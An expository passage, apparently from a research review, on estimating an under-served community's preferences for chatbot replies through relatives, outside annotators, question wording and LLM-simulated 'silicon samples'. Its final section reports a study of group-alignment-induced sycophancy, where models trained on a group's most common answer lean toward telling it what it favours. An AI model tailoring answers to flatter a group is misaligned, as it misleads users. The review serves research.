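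In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for someone else. Of these, 21 supported using a patient preference predictor if it improved accuracy, but 24 said the surrogate should decide whether to use it. They reasoned that the person who bears the responsibility should have the authority. Five feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care, and one worried about bias against underrepresented groups.

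Patients may not agree. Howard and colleagues cite earlier research in which most patients preferred whichever procedure predicted their wishes more accurately, even if it was harder on their families. An organisation that speaks for C might similarly welcome survey estimates but insist on making the final decision, even though C's members might prefer the more accurate prediction.

### From one patient to a whole community

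A patient is one person, often with a spouse who has known them for decades, while C has many members who disagree with one another, and nobody knows them all. A wife who says her husband would refuse treatment can be right about him, but a stand-in who says C prefers Y is wrong about one member in five.

Relatives can predict individuals' preferences fairly well and still give a poor estimate for the group. Suppose 200 of 1,000 members of C prefer X and the other 800 prefer Y. A designer asks one relative of each member, and each relative has a 68% chance of being right, whichever reply the member prefers. The relatives will correctly identify 136 of the X supporters, but will also wrongly say that 256 of the Y supporters prefer X. The designer will then estimate support for X at 39%, nearly double the true 20%. Asking more relatives won't help, because there will still be four times as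 many Y supporters to be wrong about.

A designer who assumed that everyone in C prefers Y would be right about 80% of individuals, which is better than the relatives did. But the designer would estimate support for X at zero, which is about 20 points too low, while the relatives' estimate is about 20 points too high.

If the designer knows how often the relatives are wrong, the error is easy to undo:

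true share = (reported share − error rate) / (1 − 2 × error rate).

Here the formula gives (0.392 − 0.32) / 0.36, or 20%. But measuring the error rate requires real answers from some members of C. The formula also assumes that relatives are equally accurate about both kinds of member, which is unlikely if most relatives favour Y themselves.

The other big, more encouraging difference is that C's members can still answer, so a designer can check these stand-ins' judgments against the members' own.

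### Members and non-members rating the same text

Research on offensive language comes closer to the designer's task. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 people living in the United States rated 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Asian people. For each post, three members of the targeted group and three non-members judged whether it would be toxic to that group. The non-members were therefore doing what a designer might ask outsiders to do for C.

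Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Some of that is chance, since two panels of three members would also sometimes disagree. But in posts about women and about Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people, non-members more often saw harm that members didn't see than missed harm that members did see. The reverse was true of posts about Asian people. For the Latino, Mexican and Muslim groups, the two kinds of error were roughly balanced. A designer therefore couldn't correct non-members' ratings by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

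A language model wrote the posts, so people might react differently to real ones. The annotators all lived in one country and spoke fluent English. If a company used the Muslim annotators' ratings for a chatbot in Indonesia, it would be relying on people who share its users' religion but live very different lives.

Other studies found outsiders to be more lenient. In *STAR* (2024), annotators judged whether an AI system had broken rules against hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes. Members of the targeted group said it had in 45% of cases, and non-members in 30%. When each rule was analysed separately, the difference was statistically significant only for hate speech, at 50% against 41%. Non-members also seemed more willing to excuse the system because it had refused a request or added a disclaimer. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports a mild tendency for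 people to rate hate against their own group as worse than others do. The tendency was not universal but was considerable among older people and Mormons.

The results may conflict partly because the studies asked different questions. Annotators in *STAR* applied a rule to a conversation, while Suvarna and colleagues asked about harm to a group. Outsiders could easily exaggerate a group's reaction when they have to imagine it, and miss something that members recognise at once when they apply a rule.

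Recruiting members of the group doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied reclaimed slurs, which are insults that some members of a targeted group now use among themselves as a sign of solidarity. They recruited 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators to label posts containing a slur their own community had reclaimed, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement within each group was low (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.06 and 0.21).

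Chance and colleagues recruited annotators through networks for AI researchers, partly to keep their education similar. The annotators were probably more alike than the members of their communities are, but they still hardly agreed. Follow-up interviews suggested that family and personal history explained some of the disagreement. People might agree more about Replies X and Y, because reclaimed slurs are an especially hard case and the posts gave little sign of who was speaking.

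### Models that predict members' ratings

A designer with some ratings from a group can train a model to predict how the group would rate new texts. Gordon and colleagues introduced an early and influential version, jury learning, in 2022. Their model learned to predict how each annotator would label a comment. A designer then specified the make-up of a jury, for example twelve people including four Muslim women, and the system drew annotators who fitted the description, predicted their votes and returned a verdict. This made designers choose openly whose judgment counted, whereas in ordinary training that depends on who signed up to annotate. The next year, Fleisig and colleagues combined predictions of individual ratings with a prediction of which group a text targeted, to estimate how members of that group would rate it.

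A jury can only draw on people in the training data, so if a designer reserved four seats for C, the system would have nobody to put in them. Filling those seats with people from B would be another way of using a donor group, though the word "jury" might make it sound like more than that.

Suvarna and colleagues trained classifiers on the labels from members of the targeted groups. Existing moderation tools matched those labels only 63.6% of the time on average. About 40% of the posts were toxic, so a tool that labeled every post non-toxic would have matched about 60% of the time. The better of the new classifiers beat the strongest existing system by 5.5%. Members' ratings contain something that general-purpose tools miss, but a classifier like this needs thousands of ratings. It also learns one yes-or-no label per post, so it can't show a designer how divided the members were.

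### Asking raters where they judge from

The ratings in a typical dataset don't show whether the rater drew on experience or imagination. Munir and colleagues found that researchers often treat annotators as interchangeable, or reduce their identities to a few coarse labels. Even a correct label may not help, because different parts of a person's identity, such as gender or income, may shape different judgments.

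In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) had 30 crowd workers rate the fairness of advertisements for a secretary job and a beauty product. The workers then highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each with the parts of their identity that had influenced them, and explained why. The researchers call this reflexive annotating.

Some workers reasoned from their own lives, while others without relevant experience imagined themselves in another person's place, as one man did when he thought about employers who hire only women. Several admitted that they couldn't judge some things, such as what disabled people need. One woman called the job advertisement "very fair", then realized that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual people.

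A designer could use these explanations to separate predictions about C that rest on experience from those that rest on sympathy, and then test which are more accurate. Arzberger and colleagues didn't test this. They studied only how people reasoned about fairness, so there is no evidence yet that reflection makes anyone a better judge of another group's preferences. It might make people more thoughtful and confident without making their predictions more accurate.

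Workers also spent an average of 32 minutes writing two short texts. Some found it painful to revisit discrimination or uncomfortable to think about their own advantages, and others wrote as little as they could. For thousands of routine comparisons, it would be more realistic to ask each rater a single question about how they know C, with the options "I live there", "I grew up there", "a close relative does", "I work with people from there", and "I'm guessing".

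### How to word the question

Suppose a designer asks 100 raters from A to "choose the better reply for users in C". Half of them give their own opinion, and 40 of those 50 choose X. The other half try to predict what most people in C want, and all 50 correctly choose Y. The designer records 40% support for X, although actual support is 80% in A and 20% in C, and cannot tell from the data that the raters interpreted the question in two different ways.

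Even asking "Which reply would people in C prefer?" loses information. Raters who know C well should all answer Y, so the better the raters are, the closer the recorded support for X gets to zero. A designer who wants to know what percentage of people in C prefer X has to ask raters to estimate that percentage.

| What the designer wants to know | Question | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| A member's own preference | Which reply would you rather receive? | Members of C |
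| The spread of opinion in C | Out of 100 adults in C, how many would rather receive Reply X? | Any stand-in, and members too |
| One person's preference | Which reply would your sister choose for herself? | Relatives and carers |
| What would do C most good | Which reply would leave people in C better off? | People who know about the effects |

Members of C need to know whether they are being asked for their own preference or the group's, just as outsiders do. A woman in C may prefer X and know that most of her neighbours prefer Y. If the form asks only which reply is better "for people in C", she has to choose between giving her own preference and giving theirs, and the designer won't know which she gave.

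Questions about preference and welfare are especially easy to confuse. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* treats predicting and deciding as separate steps, because a person may know what their partner would want and still choose something else. The question "What would you choose for her?" on a form does not separate what she would want, what would be good for her, and what the respondent would decide.

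The little direct evidence on wording favours explicit instructions. *Prediction of life-story narrative* also cites a review in which relatives predicted more accurately when researchers specifically told them to decide as the patient would. Accuracy was also higher when relatives had to choose an answer and couldn't say "don't know". That may be partly because "don't know" is never scored as correct, while some forced guesses are right by chance. A designer should probably keep the "don't know" option, because it identifies people whose guesses would add only noise.

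Stand-ins should also see the actual replies and the situation, not a summary such as "advice that respects the family". In a trial of 14 patient-surrogate pairs that Clayton and colleagues describe, every surrogate who watched a video of a person with advanced dementia predicted their patient's wishes correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. The trial is too small to give a reliable estimate of the effect's size, but showing people what they are judging takes very little effort.

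Telling raters to ignore their own opinions may not work. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that surrogates can't entirely put their own wishes aside, even when they believe they should. It is safer to ask raters for their own preference in a separate question, vary the order of the two questions at random, and use the answers to check for projection. If outsiders who prefer X think that 60 in 100 people in C agree with them, while outsiders who prefer Y think that only 25 in 100 people in C prefer X, many of them are projecting, and the average depends heavily on which outsiders took part.

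Raters should make their prediction before they see anyone else's. Munir and colleagues report that annotators tend to confirm a plausible suggestion from a machine, and that workers who fear losing pay give the answer they think the client wants. The instructions can say that pay doesn't depend on agreeing with other raters. The dataset should include the exact question with each answer, because without it a community member's vote for an option looks identical to an outsider's guess that the community would choose that option.

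## Using language models as synthetic members of the group

A designer can also put these questions to a language model, whose training text probably included something about C. The model can generate answers for a thousand imaginary members in an afternoon. Methods for doing this differ mainly in how much real information about C they need.

### Describing a person and asking the model to answer

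The simplest method is persona prompting. The designer describes a person, tells the model to answer as that person, and gives it a question with fixed options. A set of many such answers is a synthetic sample, often called a silicon sample. For C, the designer might write 1,000 descriptions that together match the census on age, sex and religious practice, have the model choose between Replies X and Y as each person, and count the choices.

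Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, did this for Singapore. Each prompt told GPT-5.4 that the year was 2020 and a researcher had come to visit, then listed 14 facts about a real survey respondent, including home language, ethnicity, religion and parents' education. A designer who copied this method would need to know C's make-up but not its opinions, because those all come from the model's training.

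The approach became popular after Argyle and colleagues published *Out of One, Many* in 2023. They gave GPT-3 descriptions of real respondents to American election surveys and found that its answers reproduced many of the patterns in the respondents' own answers, including how they voted. In 2024 Bisbee and colleagues reported that synthetic answers varied too little and changed with the wording of the prompt and the date of the test. Both teams tested models that are now obsolete, and Lam and colleagues warn against assuming that findings from 2023 hold for newer models.

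### Matching answers the group has already given

If C has answered other questions, the designer can use those answers to decide how much weight to give each persona. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, do this in two stages. A language model first writes up to 300 personas from lists of traits such as political ideology, and the program favours kinds of persona whose answers vary most. A regression then weights the personas so that their combined answers match the population's known totals, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.

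Suppose an old survey found that 30% of C thought young people should choose their own careers. Persona P agrees and persona Q disagrees, so P gets a weight of 0.3 and Q a weight of 0.7. If P prefers Reply X and Q prefers Reply Y, the estimate is that 30% of C would prefer Reply X. Real applications fit weights for many personas to dozens of questions at once.

On 14 American surveys, the mean squared error on questions held back from the fitting was 0.014, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points for each answer option. Personas based on census profiles had a typical error of 17 points, even after the same kind of weighting. On one survey, counting all the personas equally instead of fitting their weights to real answers doubled the typical error from about 9 points to 18.

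The method did worse in Hong Kong, where the typical error was about 15 points, compared with 12 in the United States and Britain. The estimates leaned towards American answers, and errors were generally larger on questions where Hong Kong and the United States differed more. Personas written for Americans, with weights refitted to Hong Kong's answers, did better on average than personas written for Hong Kong. But the Hong Kong personas were more often the more accurate ones on questions that divided the two places, which are the questions a designer would most want to get right for C.

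This method needs C's answer totals on dozens of questions. These may exist even for a group with no chatbot raters, since a national survey could have included that group. But Wang and colleagues designed the weights to predict answers to other questions in the same survey, so using them to predict choices between chatbot replies would go well beyond their intended purpose.

### Several perspectives for each kind of person

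*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no opinion data. Its system starts with age and gender, and a language model adds education, religion or ethnicity when they seem relevant to the question. The system lists every combination of these traits and removes implausible ones. It writes a persona for each remaining combination and generates several perspectives for each persona. For a religious woman over 40 in C, one perspective might stress duty to her parents and another the strain of living with them. The model estimates the probability of each answer from each perspective, and the system averages these estimates within each combination and then across combinations.

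The researchers tested this on 2,088 survey questions covering 131 countries. They measured the gap between predicted and real answers with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the two match exactly. The distance was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than for Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on text from different communities. In a smaller comparison covering 19 countries, the distance was also lower than for Prompts to Proxies with all four models tested, even though that method used real answers.

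The remaining error was large. With one of the better models, the distance was about 0.27 for subgroups defined by traits such as age and religion. If the measure runs from 0 to 1 and a question has only two possible answers, that is the distance between a group where 20% choose one answer and a group where 50% choose it. Most survey questions have more options, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests an error similar to the error from using B's answers for C.

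Counting every combination of traits equally also worked better than weighting each by its share of the population. The correct population shares should give the best total if every subgroup's opinion is estimated accurately, but Wu and colleagues found that estimates tended to be worse for the larger subgroups, which helps explain the result. The shares were also only approximate, because the system multiplies the figures for separate traits as though the traits were unrelated. Like raking, this can give the wrong size for a combined group such as religious women.

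The designer needs public population statistics for C's country, broken down by traits that distinguish C's members from everyone else. Even then, the researchers acknowledge that the language model that removes implausible combinations of traits can also remove real ones. It might, for example, remove a small religious minority.

### Training on six plus or minus signs

Another method changes the model itself. Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026), in *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, start from a country's scores for trust, risk taking, patience, altruism, and willingness to return favours and to punish unfairness, but use only whether each score is positive or negative. These signs determine which response counts as preferred in each of 658 machine-written pairs, where one response to a short scenario shows more of a trait than the other. If a country's trust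 score is positive, for example, the more trusting response is preferred. The researchers then use DPO to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to the model, on these artificial preferences.

To apply the method to C, somebody would need to have measured all six traits in a survey of C. The method also discards most of the survey's findings. Mexico and Russia have the same six signs, so their training labels are identical, and the method could not distinguish C from another group with the same signs.

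The researchers trained adapters for 16 countries and tested them on new survey questions without naming the country. The adapters' trust scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the countries' original trust scores, so the training carried over to new wording. But the correlation with people's actual answers to the new questions was only 0.32 for trust (interval −0.22 to 0.77) and −0.04 for risk taking.

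The adapters also matched the human answer totals less closely than the original model did when its prompt just named the country. On average, 49% of the adapters' answers would have had to change to match the human totals, compared with 37% for the original model. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues caution that the runs may not have used identical settings. They conclude that a model can retain the facts it was trained on without resembling the people those facts describe.

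### Why synthetic people are too predictable

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of synthetic respondents with the individuals they imitate. Suchecki and Florès took 14,000 people from 28 countries in the European Social Survey and gave two models 31 facts about each person: their country, nine social circumstances such as age and income, and 21 personal values. The models then answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion, which the same people had already answered.

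| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in answers explained by the 31 facts | 19% | 70% | 73% |
| Correlation with the expected answer for someone with those facts | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the person described | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Share giving the most common answer | 30% | 47% | 46% |
| Part of the explained variance due to country | 32% | 14% | 9% |
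| Part of the explained variance due to personal values | 37% | 53% | 70% |

The models' answers were closer than real people's to the answer expected of someone with a given background, but the models predicted individuals poorly. Two women of the same age, town and religion often give different answers, but the models usually give both women the same one. Some of the variation among real people is noise, since the same person may answer differently on another day. But assuming a moderate amount of noise raises the human figure only from 19% to 27%.

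Excess predictability can also make the total wrong. Suppose 10% of C's members don't practise their religion and 65% of them prefer X, as do 15% of the members who practise. Support for X in C is then 20%, and religious practice explains about 14% of the variance in choices. If each synthetic member gives the most common answer for its type, all the non-practising members choose X and all the practising ones choose Y. Religious practice then explains all of the variance, and estimated support for X falls to 10%. On a ten-point scale, a sample could have the right average and too little spread. With only two options, the average determines the spread, so a sample with too little spread must also have the wrong average.

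The last two rows of the table are a particular concern for C. Among real people, country mattered nearly as much as personal values, but the models relied far more on whichever stated value sounded closest to the question. In answers about personal responsibility for climate change, caring for nature accounted for 62% of what the 31 facts explained for GPT-5-mini, and 25% for people. A model may therefore give too little weight to living in C if the reasons C's members prefer Y don't appear in the list of values.

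Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't restore the missing disagreement. When Suchecki and Florès put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas, the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among real people that their backgrounds don't explain. Giving the model more biographical detail may not help much either. They cite an analysis by Florès of digital twins (synthetic versions of particular people), in which twins based on 500 of a person's earlier answers were no more accurate than twins based on demographics alone (0.757 against 0.765).

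### Reasonable averages in Singapore

Lam and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's answers to 27 questions about immigration and ethics with those of 2,012 Singaporeans, using 30 synthetic copies of each person. The average synthetic answers were off by about 0.4 standard deviations, a result they call moderately faithful. But the synthetic answers varied less than the real ones on every question, and their standard deviations were only about 24% as large.

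On eight questions, every synthetic Singaporean gave the same answer. For example, all of them said that benefits fraud is never justifiable, while the real average was 2.5 on a scale where 1 means "never" and 10 means "always". Synthetic answers about homosexuality had about 70% of the real spread, perhaps because public argument about it is easy to find in text.

Some of the synthetic averages were also inaccurate. Singaporeans averaged 0.52 on whether immigration gives asylum to persecuted people, where 0 means disagree and 2 means agree, while the synthetic sample averaged 1.76. Asking all the questions in a single prompt lowered the synthetic average to 1.30 and halved the cost, but it did not restore the missing spread in the answers.

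### When the totals match but the people don't

A synthetic sample can match the group's totals on every question and still contain people unlike anyone in the group. Suppose the 20% of C who prefer X also want informal replies, and everyone else wants formal ones. A synthetic sample might also have 20% who prefer X and 20% who want informal replies, but make them different people. Then 40% of the synthetic members want a combination that nobody in C wants, and no synthetic member both prefers X and wants informal replies, as the real minority does.

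Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how well synthetic samples represent individual respondents, using 100 questions from each of two American surveys. They compared samples of 100 real and 100 synthetic people with the same demographic traits. For each real person, they found the synthetic person with the most similar set of answers and measured the distance between the two. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, to focus on the people the synthetic sample represented worst, and divided it by the same figure for distances between real people. A second sample of real people scores about 1.00, and higher scores are worse.

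| Source of the answers | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, with totals corrected to match the real ones | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Each answer drawn at random from the real totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| A statistical model of how pairs of answers go together | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The last two rows had an advantage because the researchers built them from the real answers. Still, drawing every answer separately did better than all six models in the main test, even though it produces people with no consistent outlook. Correcting the models' totals put them slightly ahead of the random draws but behind the statistical model. Generating more people helped only slowly. With 10,000 synthetic people for every 100 real ones, the three models the researchers tested at that size still scored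 above 1.09 on the World Values Survey.

To estimate C's support for X, the designer needs only the total. Combinations of preferences matter when a synthetic sample supplies thousands of comparisons for training, because a model that adapts to its users learns from those comparisons which preferences go together.

Stronger models may do better, and none of these tests used the best ones available at the end of 2026. So far, larger models have brought modest gains. When Kumagae and Kaneko tried GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both scored slightly better than the random draws on the election survey, but neither matched the statistical model on either survey.

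### The groups that models know least about

C is missing from preference data partly because of its language, poverty or distance from the companies that hire raters. The same things tend to keep a community's writing off the internet, so the model's training data are likely to contain least about the groups that most need a stand-in. Lam and colleagues say that even Singapore, a rich country with a great deal of published writing in English, has thin training data compared with Western countries. They call the resulting gap between synthetic and human samples there "a first-order threat to inference". They also cite an earlier Singaporean study in which synthetic answers were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44.

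A synthetic sample's accuracy for other groups is weak evidence that it will be accurate for a group whose feedback is missing. Researchers can test a synthetic sample only where real answers exist, which is mostly where surveys are common. Kumagae and Kaneko tested only Americans. Wu and colleagues could check 79% of their subgroups against individual survey records, and the rest were from 17 countries with no public records. A method accurate to within five points for groups A and B could still be off by 40 points for group C.

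The training text may also include published survey results. A model could then do well on a famous survey partly because it had learned the results, which wouldn't help with a question nobody has asked C.

Preference training makes the problem circular in another way. Developers have adjusted most chatbots to suit the available raters, so a designer who asks one to play a member of C is consulting a model shaped by A and B. In the European comparison, both models' answers showed less religiosity and more interest in politics than people's did. Among the real respondents, 33% said they were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 80% of Gemini's answers and 89% of GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès can't say whether preference training caused this, but they cite research on Americans in which models without such training matched the real spread of opinion more closely. Galatolo and Beloucif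 reached a similar conclusion when they compared models' activations before and after preference training.

A model's answers don't reveal when it has too little information. When Suchecki and Florès removed the three facts that had most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers to each question, the share of answers going to the most common option rose from 45% to 55%, and the remaining facts gained influence. The model did not become more hesitant. If the same thing happens when a model knows little about C, the community's members will appear to the designer to agree with each other. Such agreement can also reflect a stereotype, as when a model imitates what outsiders say about a group.

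### Using synthetic answers to plan real questions

The strongest argument for synthetic respondents is that they can help a designer decide what to ask. Mistakes do little harm at that stage if real people answer afterwards, and synthetic answers are cheap enough to try hundreds of versions of a question. Lin (2024) defends a role of this kind in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*. Lin denies that a model can replace human participants, partly because developers train models to be accurate and helpful rather than typical, but argues that a model can simulate many points of view, provided researchers check what it suggests against human data.

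Commercial research offers some support. Suchecki and Florès describe a project by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive that used 57 surveys of new personal-care products, which had 9,300 human responses. A language model wrote a free-text reaction to each product, and software converted it to a rating. The resulting ranking of products was about 90% as reliable as a ranking from asking people a second time. Ranking ideas is easier than estimating percentages, because an error that affects every product equally doesn't change the order.

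Suppose the designer has 500 pairs of replies but can show C's members only 50. Synthetic members of A and C could judge all 500, and the designer could then show C's real members the 50 pairs on which the two synthetic groups differ most. If the model has learned that C's members consult their families more often, the pair X and Y will rank near the top, even if the model estimates C's support for X at zero. Kim found that synthetic answers improved a regression even though they were poor estimates themselves, which gives some reason to expect this to work.

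The designer would miss any difference the model fails to predict. If synthetic members of A and C agree about a pair of replies on how to speak to a doctor, the real members of C will never see that pair, even if they would have objected. Choosing perhaps 15 of the 50 pairs at random could reveal such differences, and would also show whether the model's choices were any better than random ones.

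Synthetic pilots can show that a small change in wording shifts the answers, or that nearly every synthetic member picks the same option. But either result may reflect a peculiarity of the model, because prompts can affect models in ways that questions don't affect people. A synthetic member of C is also unlikely to say that both replies are wrong, or that nobody in C would ask a machine about this, especially if the prompt allows only X or Y as an answer.

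People who develop these methods mostly accept such limits. Suchecki and Florès support using synthetic respondents to explore ideas, test questionnaires and compare broad groups, but not to study differences within a group or to stand in for individuals. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, so the warning goes against a commercial interest. Lam and colleagues call synthetic samples of Singaporeans "exploratory instruments at best". Wu and colleagues say their estimates should not replace surveys or consultation with affected communities.

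Even the benefit for planning remains largely unproven. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues propose their adapters for choosing survey questions before fieldwork, but acknowledge they haven't shown that the adapters improve the choice. They suggest having experts choose questions with and without the adapters, then comparing the two sets in a pilot with real people. A designer could run a small version of this test with C by asking a few of its members to suggest pairs of replies and checking whether the model had identified the same disagreements.

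## Harm to how a group is portrayed

A synthetic sample can correctly put C's support for X at 20% and still describe C badly. Designers usually also read the reasons the synthetic members give, repeat them in meetings, base replies on them, and sometimes train a model on them. A mistake in those reasons therefore affects C's members even when the percentage is accurate.

There are at least four such mistakes, and each is a representational harm. In every row below, the estimate of 20% is correct.

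| Harm | What the designer reads about C | What is true of C |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking in an outsider's version of the group's voice | "In our culture, family comes first" | Members talk about the uncle who will be paying the rent |
| Flattening | Everyone who chooses Y cites respect for elders | Some cite money, some affection, and some would ask a sister but never their parents |
| Treating identity as the cause of opinion | People choose Y because they belong to C | People choose Y mostly because they live with relatives, and so do people in A who live with relatives |
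| Erasure | C consists of religious men and religious women | One member in ten doesn't practise the religion |

Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. A designer could prompt for ten different reasons to choose Y, which would reduce the flattening, but all ten might be reasons only outsiders imagine.

### Members' own words and outsiders' imitations

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested whether a model told to speak as a member of a group answers more like members or like outsiders imagining them. The study covered 16 identities: three racial groups, three genders, four combinations of race and gender, three generations, and people with attention deficit disorders, impaired vision or no disability. For each identity, the researchers recruited 100 Americans who held it and 100 who didn't, 3,200 people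 in all. Members answered as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers also told four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to speak from each identity's perspective, and collected 100 answers to each question.

The questions were open-ended. One asked what it is like to be such a person in American society, two asked about political issues such as immigration, and others asked people to judge whether messages were toxic or to rephrase complaints positively. The researchers deleted explicit identity words from the answers, then used six measures to check whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'. Two measures compared wording, two compared meaning, and two compared positions on a five-point scale, such as how hard the answer made life sound. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons per question.

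| Identity | Significantly closer to outsiders on what life is like | Significantly closer to outsiders on politics |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

Answers for women and for Generation Z also resembled outsiders' imitations in more than half the comparisons on politics. This did not happen on the toxicity and rephrasing tasks, because identity made little difference to anyone's answers there. Responding as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border" in its opinion on immigration. A sighted person imagining blindness might well write that, but it is not evidence of what blind people think about immigration.

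These counts are weaker evidence than they seem because the six measures score the same answers. Some human participants also seem to have used chatbots. One researcher read the answers about daily life for four identities and judged that six of the 100 outsiders writing as non-binary people had probably used one, compared with two of the 100 non-binary participants. The same researcher judged that eight outsiders writing as women had probably used one, and none of the women had. The team found no reliable way to filter these answers out. A model's answers would resemble them, especially on measures based on the single closest human answer, so the chatbot-written answers may account for part of the result for these two groups. The researchers made no such estimate for impaired vision.

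Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers train models. Text on the web is rarely labeled with its author's identity. If a blind person's post about immigration never mentions blindness, a model can't learn to associate the post with blind people. Many of the texts that do contain the words "blind person" are by sighted people. White people seldom mention being White, so much of the explicit discussion of them may also come from others.

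Training also rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, which favours common answers over rare ones. On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than group members' answers. A hundred answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered about three of the five points on the scale. When asked about non-binary life, the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, whereas one human participant described using both "he" and "they".

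The researchers tried three alternatives for cases where a team still wants simulated answers:

- Names instead of labels. Prompting with "Darnell Pierre" rather than "a Black man" usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way. It helped less with White identities, and no name indicates that someone is blind or non-binary.
- More randomness. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words, increased variety, but GPT-4 became incoherent before it matched people.
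- Descriptions without demographics. If the aim is only to collect a wide range of ideas, personas built from hobbies and habits produced at least as much range as race, gender or disability did.

The last option helps a designer find faults in a chatbot, but not learn what C thinks.

### What newer models do

The models in that study are obsolete, but later work has tested parts of the result on newer ones. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open-weight models describe themselves as members of 15 groups defined by race and gender. Descriptions of non-binary people varied the least and relied the most on stock words. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the text for Hispanic personas was in another language. Using names to indicate identity again helped, as did presenting the identity through an interview. A model with 7 billion parameters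 did better than one with 70 billion.

A portrayal can be positive and still oversimplify a group. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) compared posts that three models wrote as disabled people with Reddit posts by disabled people. The models' posts were much more cheerful and left out a good deal of hardship. Non-binary participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) felt that ChatGPT did the opposite, reducing a non-binary person to a struggle over gender. Asking for more positive portrayals would therefore help non-binary people but make the problem worse for disabled people.

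Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, used 15 American surveys to test how eight models simulate people with several identities at once. Among real respondents, the effects of two traits roughly add up. If one trait moves opinion five points from the national average and another moves it ten, people with both are about 15 points away. Each model made characteristic errors for each trait alone, so a model that used both traits should have combined those errors. In 75% to 82% of cases, its error was closer to the error for one trait alone than to the combined error. Because of noise, a model that combined traits perfectly would still score about 40% on this test, and one that always ignored a trait would score about 84%. On two of the surveys, GPT-5.5 scored 79.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 77.8%.

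Race and religion had the strongest effects on real opinion, but they were also the traits that dropped out most often relative to their real influence. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, the neglected identities were mainly minority ones, including Black, Asian, Jewish and atheist, while being White had too much influence. If C is a religious minority, a designer who asks for "a woman of 30 in C with a low income" may get an answer that reflects only the woman's age and sex, even though the prompt named C.

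The researchers also found that the models' answers within each group varied more than real people's, which counts against flattening. But the form of the request may explain why this result differs from the synthetic samples in Singapore and Europe, which varied too little. The researchers mainly asked each model to divide 1,000 hypothetical people among the options, whereas those samples came from models answering as one person at a time.

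The evidence that models treat identity as the cause of opinion is stronger. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models' answers with people's real answers to an American survey and an international one. Political views explained about 10% of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. A team using the synthetic answers to find which segment of the public held a view most strongly would have picked the wrong segment at least half the time.

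People also exaggerate group differences, but apparently much less than models do. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), software could identify the group that a set of word associations was meant to represent far more easily when a model had written them than when people had, even when the people had been prompted to think about group differences. Stereotypes also vary between models, so a designer who switched to another supplier's model might get a different stereotype of C. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), partisan personas were supposed to reason from a briefing, but those played by GPT-5.1 followed a stereotype of hostility to the other party, and those played by Gemini followed one of favouritism towards their own.

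### Training on a group's most common answer

A group's real answers can also lead to harm if the designer keeps only the most common one. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, adapted four small open-weight models to 13 American groups defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. They turned survey questions into chat messages and generated replies arguing for each possible answer. For each group, they labelled the reply arguing for its most common answer as preferred and replies arguing for other answers as rejected. If 40% of a group chose one answer, 35% another and 25% a third, training would push the model away from the answers 60% of the group gave.

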